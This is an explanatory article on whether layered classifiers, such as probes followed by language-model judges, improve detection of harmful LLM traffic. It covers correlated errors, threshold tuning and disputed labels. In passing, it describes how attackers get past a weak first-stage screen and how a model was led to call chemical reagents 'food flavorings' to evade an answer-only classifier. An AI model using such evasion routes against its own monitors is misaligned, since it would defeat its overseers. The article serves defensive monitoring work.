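# Whether layered classifiers improve detection of harmful content when the base signal is weak

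## What a layered detector is and what makes a signal weak

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, usually check conversations for harmful content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon or help with breaking into a computer network. They do this with classifiers, separate programs that sort conversations into harmful and harmless. The best classifiers are often language models themselves, and running one over every conversation is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches can add up to the full cost of the original service. Developers therefore often build a layered detector, which starts with a cheap classifier, accepts that it makes mistakes, and adds other checks that run after it or alongside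 it.

An extra layer can save money without catching more harmful content. Whether it catches more depends a good deal on why the cheap classifier was weak.

### From content to a decision

Most classifiers compute a score and then turn it into a decision. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that developers train on the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes as it processes text. In the system that Kramár and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, the probe condenses the activations for a prompt into a single number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if that number is above a threshold. The developer can then block the prompt, pass it to another classifier or send it to a person. Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more prompts, both harmful and harmless, without changing how well it can tell the two apart.

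Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the system flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all traffic that is harmful:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

When harmful traffic is very rare, false positives far outnumber true positives, so precision is poor even for a detector with reasonably high recall and a reasonably low false positive rate.

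All of these except prevalence change with the threshold, but the AUC (also written AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all harmless traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, considered the ordinary AUC unreliable for their purpose and measured a variant restricted to FPRs between 0.1% and 10%.

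### Ways of adding a layer

The simplest arrangement is a gated cascade. The first stage, the screen, uses little compute and scores all traffic. Whatever scores above its threshold goes to a second stage, which uses more compute and makes the final decision. The system treats everything else as harmless. The escalation rate is the share of traffic that the screen sends on. The average compute per item is the compute for the first stage plus the escalation rate times the compute for the second. The system has not yet refused an escalated item, so a false alarm at the first stage wastes some compute but does not bother the user, as McKenzie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The developer can therefore set the screen's threshold quite low.

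A gated cascade cannot recover an item that its first stage missed, because the second stage never receives it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this by getting the weak model to classify a prompt as safe with high confidence, which lets them avoid the strong model entirely.

A deferral band sets two thresholds on the first stage's score. The detector treats items below the lower threshold as harmless and items above the upper one as harmful, and sends only the uncertain items in between to the second stage. If a developer replaces a single threshold with a band around it, the second stage can catch harmful items that scored just below the old threshold and clear harmless ones that scored just above it. Harmful items that score below the lower threshold never reach the second stage, so it cannot catch them.

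Another rule flags an item whenever any detector fires. It recovers misses because every detector checks every item, but false alarms accumulate too. This rule and the gated cascade are the two extremes of a deferral band. If the upper threshold is so high that the first stage can never flag an item by itself, the band becomes a gate. If the lower threshold is so low that the first stage can never clear an item, the system flags whatever either detector would flag.

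A score ensemble combines the scores of several detectors, for instance in a weighted average, and applies one threshold to the result. If one detector gives an item a middling score and the other a very high one, the average can still exceed the threshold, so an ensemble can recover misses provided that both detectors score the item. In the production system of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, only some items reach both detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every exchange (a user's prompt together with the model's response) and a language-model classifier that scores only the exchanges the probe escalates. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. This averaging can correct the probe's score for an escalated exchange, but it can't recover a harmful exchange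 that the probe scored below the escalation threshold.

In the last option, the developer retrains the existing classifier with an extra feature, meaning another piece of information about each item, instead of adding a second detector. The retrained classifier scores all traffic again, and an item that looked harmless without the new information may look harmful with it.

### A million exchanges

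Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its screen has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The screen catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Precision is 90 out of roughly 10,090, or about 0.9%.

This would be unusable if every flag led to a refusal. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues list even that rate among the factors that limited its deployment.

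A second stage of the same quality can then be added as a gate, which receives about 1% of the traffic. If its errors are independent of the screen's, it confirms 81 of the 90 harmful exchanges that reach it (90%) and wrongly confirms about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms (1%). Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, but the gate misses nine harmful exchanges that the screen had caught.

A layer improves detection if the whole system has higher recall at the same FPR, or fewer false alarms at the same recall. The better precision and worse recall here don't show whether detection improved, because the developer could have produced both changes without a second stage by raising the screen's threshold.

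That comparison requires assuming something about the scores, for example that those of harmful and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal width. If the developer then raised the screen's threshold until only 100 false alarms remained, the screen alone would catch about 46 harmful exchanges, compared with 81 for the cascade. So the gate improves detection by a wide margin, even though recall fell when the developer added it.

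| Rule | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Screen, then second stage as a gate | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Flag if either detector fires | 99 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Screen alone, higher threshold | about 46 | about 100 | 31% |

On the same bell-curve assumption, the screen's AUC is about 0.995, which is close to perfect, even though more than 99% of its flags are wrong.

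The gate's success depends largely on the detectors making independent errors. If they fail on the same items, their errors are correlated, which limits what the second detector can add. The choice of baseline detector also matters. At a fixed threshold, the second stage of a gated cascade flags only items it would also have flagged if run on all the traffic. Compared with running the second stage alone, adding the gate can prevent some false alarms and usually saves a great deal of computing, but it cannot raise recall.

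### Where cascades come from

Layered detectors are usually traced back to the face detector that Viola and Jones described in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001). It slid a small window over an image at every position and scale and checked each window for a face. Their test set of 130 images gave 75 million windows and 507 faces, or about one face per 150,000 windows. Henry Rowley and colleagues had already used a fast neural network to pick out candidate regions for a slower one. Viola and Jones extended the idea to 38 stages, with rejection at any stage final. One first stage they describe uses two brightness comparisons, such as whether the eye region is darker than the cheeks. With its threshold set low enough to pass every face in a validation set, it also passed 40% of the windows without faces. In the full cascade, most windows were rejected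 so early that the detector computed an average of 10 of its 6,061 features per window.

In a later journal article, Viola and Jones set out the arithmetic behind the million-exchange example. The recalls of the stages multiply, and so do their FPRs. Ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces give a recall of about 90% and an FPR of about six in a million. But each stage's rates apply only to the windows that reach it, and the windows that survive the early stages are harder to classify, so later stages have a higher FPR at a given recall. The example was therefore optimistic in assuming that the second stage kept its 1% FPR on exchanges the screen had wrongly flagged.

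They also compared a cascade of ten classifiers, with 20 features each, against one classifier with 200 features. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was almost ten times faster. The experiment was small, and the single classifier's training included the hard examples that the cascade had found, so the comparison may understate the benefit of the staged approach.

To improve accuracy, Viola and Jones used a different method in the 2001 paper, a majority vote of three similar detectors. At a setting that allowed 10 false detections on the test set, recall rose from 76.1% to 81.1%. At 78 false detections the gain was one percentage point, and at 167 the vote did slightly worse than the single detector. Viola and Jones attributed the modest improvement to correlation between the detectors' errors.

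Researchers applied the idea to language models about two decades later. Kramár and colleagues trace it through 2023 work on AI control, which combined a weak but trusted model, a strong but untrusted one and human reviewers, to the present use of probes as a first line of defence. Harmful content is extremely rare in this setting, and the same rarity made cascades attractive for detecting faces. Unlike faces, however, harmful content can be deliberately disguised to get past the first stage.

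### Weak detectors and weak evidence

A detector can be weak even when the content contains all the evidence it needs. Kramár and colleagues tested classifiers on very long prompts in which they had placed a request for help with a cyberattack next to, or in between, whole repositories of ordinary code. A probe that averages its score over all the tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) missed 99.13% of these attacks, presumably because a few harmful lines barely change the average for such a long text. Another probe, which uses activations from the same model but scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest result, missed only 3.03%. It also flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe, but that difference can hardly explain the gap in missed attacks.

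A signal can also be weak because the request doesn't show whether the sender means harm. OpenAI's announcement *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer may send this before releasing a product, and so may a thief who has stolen the code and wants to break into the product. If both send the same words and the same file, no classifier that reads only those can tell the two apart, and adding more classifiers over the same input won't help. Only further information, such as who is asking, could separate them. OpenAI responded with a pilot scheme that bases access on trust and gives defenders its most capable models first.

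The strength of the evidence can depend on how much of an exchange a classifier reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that attackers got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answers. A classifier that reads only the answer has little evidence of harm, but one that also reads the prompt can identify what the words stand for. Stacking more classifiers on the answer alone would not supply that missing information.

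Real traffic mixes the two problems, and error rates alone do not show which one caused the errors. Kramár and colleagues built a test set of hard negatives, harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones, with requests such as "Explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited the Apache Struts vulnerability". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives and missed 8.58% of the short attacks. The costlier and more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged fewer hard negatives (6.71%) but missed more attacks (16.01%), which is what one might expect if the text often contains too little information to show whether a request is harmful. But security experts had labelled both sets, so they at least thought they could tell, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the labels are wrong. One way to find out would be to give several experts only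 what the classifier saw. A better detector could correct the classifier's errors in cases where the experts agree with each other, but another classifier over the same text would add little in cases where they disagree.

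## How much a second detector can add

In the million-exchange example, the gate cut false alarms from about 10,000 to 100 because its errors were independent of the screen's. Here, independence means that the gate flags 1% of harmless exchanges whether the screen flagged or passed them, and that its recall is the same for harmful exchanges the screen caught as for those it missed. Two good classifiers with independent errors still agree on most exchanges, because both are usually right.

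### Independent errors

A detector's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its FPR. The screen's is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so it is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful exchange as a harmless one. Each flag multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by the detector's ratio. Those odds start at about 1 to 10,000, so a flag from the screen raises them to about 90 to 10,000, which corresponds to the precision of 0.9%.

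If the errors are independent, the recalls (r) and FPRs (f) of a gate's two stages multiply, as in Viola and Jones's arithmetic, and so do their likelihood ratios:

likelihood ratio = (r₁/f₁) × (r₂/f₂)

The example's ratio becomes 90 × 90 = 8,100, so the odds are 8,100 to 10,000, or a precision of about 45%. A third independent stage of the same quality would raise precision to almost 99% but lower recall to 73%.

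In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to automated attacks on language models, where a scorer decides which attacks succeeded. They assume that 5% succeed and that a simple pattern-matching scorer has 90% recall and a 30% FPR. Its likelihood ratio is only 3, and six out of seven reported successes are false. Adding a second judge with 85% recall and a 10% FPR raises precision from 14% to 57% but lowers recall from 90% to about 77%. These are predictions from assumed error rates, and they too require the two detectors' errors to be independent.

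### Overlapping errors

Without independence, the two detectors' separate error rates only give a range for the gate's recall. Suppose each detector misses 10 of the 100 harmful exchanges. If both miss the same 10, the gate catches 90. If they miss different ones, it catches 80. In general:

max(0, r₁ + r₂ − 1) ≤ recall of the gate ≤ min(r₁, r₂)

If a gate requires both detectors to flag an item, the possible range of its recall is narrow when the detectors are accurate and wide when they are weak. With recalls of 60% and 50%, the gate could catch between 10% and 50% of harmful items.

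The same bounds hold for the FPRs, but they barely constrain precision. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless exchanges could share none of their false alarms or all 10,000, so precision in the example could be anywhere from under 1% to 100%. When harm is rare, a gate's precision depends far more on how much the detectors' false alarms overlap than on how much their misses do.

Suppose the second stage still has 90% recall and a 1% FPR over all traffic, but repeats half of the screen's false alarms. The gate still catches 81 harmful exchanges, but it also raises about 5,000 false alarms, so precision falls from 45% to about 1.6%. On the exchanges it receives, the second stage's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, down from 90. Even if it repeats only one in ten of the screen's false alarms, precision is about 7.5%, although the correlation between the two detectors' false alarms is then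 only about 0.09.

A precision of 1.6% is better than 0.9%, but the developer could have improved detection more by raising the screen's threshold instead of adding the gate. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the screen alone would catch about 85 harmful exchanges at 5,000 false alarms, compared with 81 for the gate. If the second detector repeats only one in ten of the screen's false alarms, the gate does help, catching 81 where the screen alone would catch about 70 for the same number of false alarms. In this example, the gate breaks even when the second detector repeats roughly one in three.

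Noumi and colleagues warn that a second judge from the same model family, with only a different prompt, tends to fail on the same inputs. At worst, it repeats the screen's verdict, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the cascade performs like its first stage. They advise using a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a rule-based check on a property that the first model cannot fake.

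### Combining two scores

A gate reduces each score to a yes or a no, which throws information away. We can find the most a second detector could add by assuming that the system can use both scores in full.

The usual model again assumes bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless items. Measure each detector's scores in standard deviations, and call the distance between the two means the separation, d. If we draw one harmful and one harmless item at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

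AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A separation of 0.5 gives an AUC of 0.64, and a separation of 2 gives 0.921.

Suppose a second detector has separation d₂ and its scores have correlation ρ with the first detector's scores. This correlation must hold within the harmful items and within the harmless items separately, because any two useful detectors correlate across all traffic. Subtracting ρ times the first score from the second removes the part that repeats the first score and leaves a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder's mean differs by d₂ − ρd₁ between harmful and harmless items, and its standard deviation within each group is √(1 − ρ²).

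Two uncorrelated bell-curve scores combine best when each has a weight proportional to its separation divided by its variance, and the squares of their separations (each in its own standard deviations) then add up. The combined separation, D, is therefore:

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)²/(1 − ρ²) = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂)/(1 − ρ²)

The AUC of the pair is Φ(D/√2). The table works through some cases and also gives recall at a 1% FPR.

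| d₁ | d₂ | ρ | AUC, first alone | AUC, both | Recall at 1% FPR, first alone | Recall at 1% FPR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.638 | 0.691 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.638 | 0.645 | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.638 | 0.725 | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.921 | 0.928 | 37% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 37% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.638 | 0.928 | 3.4% | 40% |

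Combining two equally weak detectors improves detection somewhat if they are independent, but hardly at all if their correlation is 0.8. A weak detector adds little to a strong one even when they are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.25 it adds nothing, because d₂ then equals ρd₁ and the part of its score that the strong detector doesn't predict carries no signal. The weak detector's AUC of 0.64 alone would not reveal this.

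In the last row, a strong second detector makes up for a weak screen, but that detector would have reached 0.921 alone, so the screen adds almost nothing to detection.

Medical researchers have run into the same problem. In a study of 27 additional blood markers for ovarian cancer, many predicted the disease well individually, but together they added little to the established marker, CA125. Starting from that study, Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building Multi-Marker Algorithms for Disease Prediction*, used a bell-curve model to work out how correlations among markers affect the AUC.

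Correlation between detectors can also help. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013), in *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, proved for bell-curve data that negative correlation between useful predictors is beneficial, and that zero correlation is often worse for discrimination than some correlation. In the formula, the remainder's separation is larger than d₂ when ρ is negative. When ρ is greater than d₂/d₁, the remainder's separation is negative, and the best rule subtracts some of the second score. With separations of 2 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 would raise the AUC to about 0.939, which is higher than if the scores were independent.

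A detector that mostly measures how technical a text is could correct a harm detector that overreacts to technical vocabulary. But the developer would have to estimate the correlation between the two scores well, and a gate could not make this correction, because in a gate a high second score never counts as evidence that a text is harmless.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the gain. Developers can, however, measure the correlation between detectors, as Anthropic did for its probe and several external classifiers.

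### Adding more detectors

Suppose a developer stacks n detectors that all have the same separation d and the same correlation ρ with each other. A plain average is then the best combination. Averaging leaves the separation between the means at d but reduces the variance from 1 to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, so:

D² = nd²/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the variance falls towards ρ but not below it, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the detectors share. D² therefore never exceeds d²/ρ. For d = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, the AUC rises from 0.64 with one detector to 0.67 with two, 0.70 with five and 0.72 with ten, and its upper limit is about 0.74. Ten independent detectors of the same quality would reach 0.87.

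A stack of n detectors with pairwise correlation ρ is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent detectors. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed sources with correlated estimation errors and called the upper bounds on their precision "remarkably low". In *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, Sorkin and Dai (1993) took much the same approach to a group of observers trying to detect a signal. The ideal group's performance depended on the number of observers, their correlation and their individual sensitivities.

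Two recent papers measured this loss in panels of language models that judge text. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes when tested on whether one sentence follows from another, and that adding judges beyond five brought negligible benefit. Neither result comes from screening traffic for harmful content, where the correlations may differ.

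These findings also cast some doubt on the advice to pick a second model from another provider. The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families but still shared most of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that model family mattered on one of its datasets, but the ten judges there were worth only 3.36 independent judges, and neither family nor prompt style nor training seed was enough to explain the shared errors. A second model from a different provider is probably better than one from the same provider, but a developer cannot assume that the two models' errors will be independent.

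Large stacks are sensitive to even slight correlation between their detectors. A simulation in *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* combined 40 markers, each of which found 32% of cancers at a 5% FPR. With its overall FPR held to 1%, the panel found at least 99% of cancers when the markers were uncorrelated, 94% at an average correlation of 0.05, and 84% at 0.15. A developer who assumes independence could therefore greatly underestimate how much a stack will miss.

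### Better readers and new information

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, shows that no cleverer way of combining the scores can get around these limits once the measurements are fixed. The best rule calculates, for each item, how many times more likely its measurements would be if it were harmful than if it were harmless, and flags the items with the highest ratios. No other rule with the same FPR has higher recall. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the weighted sum behind the separation formula is this best rule, so a neural network trained on the same two scores could at most match it.

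By the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. So a second stage that receives only the first stage's score might correct bad calibration, but it cannot add information about the item.

A second stage that reads the original text can add more than one that sees only the first score, because the score may have lost much of the information in the text. A better detector reading the same text can therefore make up for a weak first stage. For example, the probe that averaged over whole code repositories lost nearly all the evidence of an attack, but another probe on the same model's activations recovered most of it.

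No classifier can do better than an ideal reader who already knows everything relevant about how harmful and harmless texts differ. A large language model brings knowledge that the text does not contain, such as chemistry or criminal slang, and this can move a classifier closer to that limit. The added knowledge does not help where even the ideal reader would be unsure, as with the programmer and the thief who send identical requests. Only new information, such as the account's history, can strengthen weak evidence.

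How much a second detector adds in practice depends on which cases it gets right. Kotte (2026), in *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, tested this on software that labels words in a text, for example as names of people or places. The second model helped rank the first model's outputs by risk, so that a person could check the riskiest ones. Choosing the second model by its accuracy on the first model's errors gave 82% of the gain that the best available second model would have given. Choosing it by overall accuracy, the standard measure, gave about 69%, no better than picking at random.

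For some of the language models that Kotte tested, adding a probe, which is a classifier trained on the same network's internal activations, reduced the ranking error by at most 8.0%. Adding a second copy of the model, trained from a different random start, reduced it by 13.4%, and adding a different type of model reduced it by 16.3%. This suggests that adding a probe to a model may help less than adding a separately trained classifier, though the task was quite different from content moderation.

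Kotte also tested passing on only the second model's chosen labels, without its probabilities, and the average gain fell by about half, from 21.6% to 11.0%. This loss is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because converting a probability into a label can discard information that no later stage can recover from the label alone.

### Disputed labels

All of this assumes that each item has a correct label. If people who read the same text disagree about whether it is harmful, no classifier can match all of their labels, however many layers it has.

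*Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a dataset of borderline prompts drawn from the mistakes of a strong safety classifier. A developer might want a second layer for prompts like these. At least two people independently labeled 225 of the dataset's prompts. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

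If about half of those prompts were harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two annotators gave the same label about 78% of the time. If every prompt also had a right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, each would be right about 87% of the time. A perfect classifier tested against one annotator's labels would then appear wrong on about 13% of prompts. A test set like that could not show whether a second layer had reduced the FPR from 1% to 0.1%.

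More annotators per prompt would help with slips. Other disagreements arise because the prompt is ambiguous, or because annotators draw the line between harmful and harmless in different places. A more precise policy might resolve disagreements about the line, but not those about what an ambiguous prompt means. Results from the dataset suggest that some of the problem is fixable. When the dataset's creators replaced the original labels with ones from their own annotators and trained on the same prompts, average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) rose from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding annotations of the user's intent raised it to 0.822.

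Agreement varies a good deal between datasets. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports agreement of 0.799 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha, for the harmfulness of four models' answers, but only 0.534 for the answers of one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5.

Raw agreement can be especially misleading for rare categories. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which covers tweets in several languages, annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but average kappa for scams was only 0.25. Scams are rare, so nearly all of that agreement concerned tweets that were obviously not scams.

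### A measured ceiling in network traffic

*Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) shows what such ceilings can look like in real network traffic. The researchers tried to recognise the encrypted connections that attackers use to control computers they have broken into. They used 17,577 connections from 62 recordings and two kinds of evidence: the size and timing of the data packets, and the unencrypted handshake that opens a connection.

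For each pair of models compared, both models misclassified between 14% and 17% of connections. The two strongest models almost always misclassified the same connections. The best single model reached an F1 of 0.856, and averaging four models raised this to 0.878. A hypothetical combiner that is right whenever at least one model is right would have reached only 0.887.

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues conclude that no combiner over these models could recover the connections that both got wrong. This is true of any rule that picks between the models' classifications, but a rule that uses the full scores could in principle do slightly better, since two independent scores just below their thresholds can together be strong evidence. Some of the shared errors may also be errors in the labels, since 11.2% of the data consists of connections that might be mislabeled because they went to addresses close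 to known attack servers.

The improvement from averaging was much smaller than the variation between parts of the test data, and it disappeared at a realistic threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the averaged models caught none of the attackers' connections, while a single model trained on both kinds of evidence caught 13.2%.

New features made a larger difference for one type of model. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues added nine measurements of how often and how regularly a computer contacted the same destination, which a single connection cannot show. F1 rose from 0.747 to 0.856 for one model, but by only 0.013 for another type. The most influential measurement, a count of connections, partly reflected the size of each recording, but the first model still reached 0.803 without it.

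## How the thresholds of two stages trade sensitivity against false alarms

A gated cascade has two thresholds. The first determines how much traffic reaches the second stage, and the second determines which of those items the system flags. Raising either threshold lowers both recall and the FPR, so many pairs of thresholds give the same FPR but can differ a lot in recall and compute.

### How much a screen must escalate

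The screen's false alarms only use extra compute, so its threshold can be low. But harmful content the screen misses never reaches the second stage, so the system's recall cannot be higher than the screen's.

How low the screen's threshold must be depends on the separation between harmless and harmful scores. In the bell-curve model, harmless scores are centred on 0 and harmful scores on d, so a screen with threshold t escalates Φ(−t) of harmless items and Φ(d − t) of harmful ones. To keep 95% of harmful items, t must be 1.645 below the harmful mean, which means the screen escalates Φ(1.645 − d) of harmless items. When harm is rare, this is nearly the escalation rate for all traffic.

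| Separation of the screen (d) | AUC | Harmless traffic escalated at 95% recall | Harmless traffic escalated at 99% recall | Recall if only 5.5% of harmless traffic may be escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% | 97% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% | 91% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% | 63% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% | 25% | 92% |

The last column uses the escalation rate of Anthropic's two-stage system. At that rate, a screen with a separation of 1 misses almost three quarters of harmful items, so the system's recall would be 27% even if the second stage were perfect. A weak base signal therefore limits what more layers can add. The developer can raise this limit by escalating more, but a screen that sends on 74% of traffic saves very little.

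### A review queue at Google

The second stage can also be a person. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested a language model as the screen for a Google queue where people review user-reported content. The queue covers more than 20 policies, and about 90% of the reports are harmless. The researchers simplified the policies so that the model would flag too much rather than too little. They suggest, for example, replacing a rule against dehumanising or stereotyping people because of their race with a rule against mentioning a person's race. Human reviewers would then correct the false alarms.

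For 30 days the model scored a random sample of 2,700 reported items without affecting any decision, while reviewers judged the same items as usual. The researchers estimate that, at 95.1% recall, the model could have cleared 41.5% of the volume, or about 1,120 items. If 10% of the sample broke a policy, the cleared items would include about 13 violations, and about 16% of the 1,580 items left for people to review would be violations. On the bell-curve model, these figures correspond to a separation of about 1.5.

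This saves reviewers time, but they would catch fewer violations than before unless they spent that time on content that nobody would otherwise have checked. The recall estimate is also rough. The sample had only about 270 violations, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 92% to 97%, and the estimate assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are correct.

In a separate simulation by Thomas and colleagues, raising recall from 95% to 99% for comments about violent extremism reduced the share of harmless comments that the model could clear from 85.8% to 54.5%, so people would have to read more than three times as many harmless comments. If the scores had followed bell curves, the model would still have cleared about 64%. The researchers suspect that wrong labels in the test set explain part of the drop. If a harmless comment is labelled as a violation and the model gives it a very low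 score, the threshold must be even lower to "catch" it.

### Choosing both thresholds together

If the screen costs c₁ per item, the second stage costs c₂, and the screen escalates a share f of traffic, then:

average cost per item = c₁ + f × c₂

A developer can fix a budget and an FPR for the whole system and look for the pair of thresholds with the highest recall. Suppose the screen has a separation of 2 and costs 1 unit per item, the second stage has a separation of 3 and costs 100, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the system is allowed to flag at most 0.1% of harmless traffic. The two stages' FPRs then multiply, so if the screen escalates 10% of harmless items, the second stage can flag at most 1% of the harmless items it receives.

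| Harmless traffic escalated | Screen's recall | Second stage's FPR on what it receives | System's recall | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 10% | 36% | 2 |
| 5% | 64% | 2% | 53% | 6 |
| 10% | 76% | 1% | 57% | 11 |
| 20% | 88% | 0.5% | 58% | 21 |
| 36% | 95% | 0.28% | 56% | 37 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 46% | 101 |

Recall peaks when the screen escalates between 15% and 20% of harmless traffic. Beyond that, the screen drops fewer harmful items, but the second stage needs a stricter threshold to keep the system's FPR at 0.1%, and it then misses more additional harmful items than the screen saves. Raising the escalation rate from 10% to 20% almost doubles the compute and adds about one percentage point of recall.

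Tuning each stage separately misses the best pair of thresholds. A developer might reasonably require the screen to keep 95% of harmful items. That gives the 36% row, which has slightly lower recall than the 10% row and costs more than three times as much to run. Or the developer might set the second stage's threshold to flag 0.1% of all harmless traffic, then put that stage behind a screen that escalates 20%. The system's FPR would be only 0.02%, and its recall would be 41% instead of the 58% achievable at the permitted FPR.

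For each possible first threshold, the developer finds the loosest second threshold that keeps the system within its FPR limit. The developer then picks the pair with the highest recall among those within budget. If the stages' errors are correlated, the second stage will have a higher FPR on escalated items than on ordinary traffic, so the developer has to set its threshold using harmless items that the screen has escalated.

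*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to sort documents by questions such as whether a review mentions a billing problem. A small language model first reads selected passages, then the whole document if its confidence is too low, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classifies the remaining documents. For each first threshold, the method tries second thresholds from strictest to loosest until one fails an accuracy test, then chooses the cheapest pair that passed. Across 13 tasks, average accuracy was 93.8%. Tuning the stages separately gave 90.6% and cost 2.65 times as much.

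That comparison supports the argument, but He and colleagues caution that they have not audited the costs and that the stage-by-stage version still needs a separate validity check. Their target is also less suitable for rare harm because it limits total errors without distinguishing misses from false alarms. On one task with few positive cases, accuracy was 90.7%, but macro-F1, the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, was only 0.594.

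Searching many pairs also tends to select one that did well on the sample by luck. He and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted risk of a wrong choice among the first thresholds. Even so, 6 of 20 runs on one task missed the accuracy target, although the method is supposed to keep that risk at 5%. A developer should therefore check the chosen pair on fresh data.

*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) fits a probability model to a cascade's error rate and cost, then optimises all the thresholds at once. With about 300 labelled examples, its method did up to 7.2% better than a fine grid search or Bayesian optimisation. The advantage grew with the number of stages, so a grid search is probably good enough for two.

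### Thresholds from costs

Instead of fixing an FPR, a developer can put a price on each kind of error. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, c_FP the cost of flagging a harmless item and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

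If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the system should refuse anything with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

The screen faces a different choice, between escalating an item and dropping it. Escalating costs c₂, and the second stage may still miss the item if it is harmful or flag it if it is harmless. If the second stage has recall r₂ and FPR f₂ whatever the screen's score, then escalating is cheaper when:

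p > (c₂ + f₂ × c_FP) / (r₂ × c_FN + f₂ × c_FP)

Suppose a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 1, a miss as a loss of 1,000, and a run of the second stage as a loss of 0.01. If the second stage has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the screen should escalate anything with more than about a 1 in 45,000 chance of being harmful. This is why a screen's threshold can be so much lower than a threshold for refusal. The screen's threshold also depends on how well the second stage performs, since a worse second stage makes escalation less worthwhile.

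A fixed overall limit on resources leads to a similar rule. *Feature-Sharing in Cascade Detection Systems with Multiple Applications* (2017) showed that the right penalty for passing an item on is the amount of resources used by the next stage's measurements, multiplied by a weight derived from that limit. Earlier work had wrongly treated the penalties at different stages as independent.

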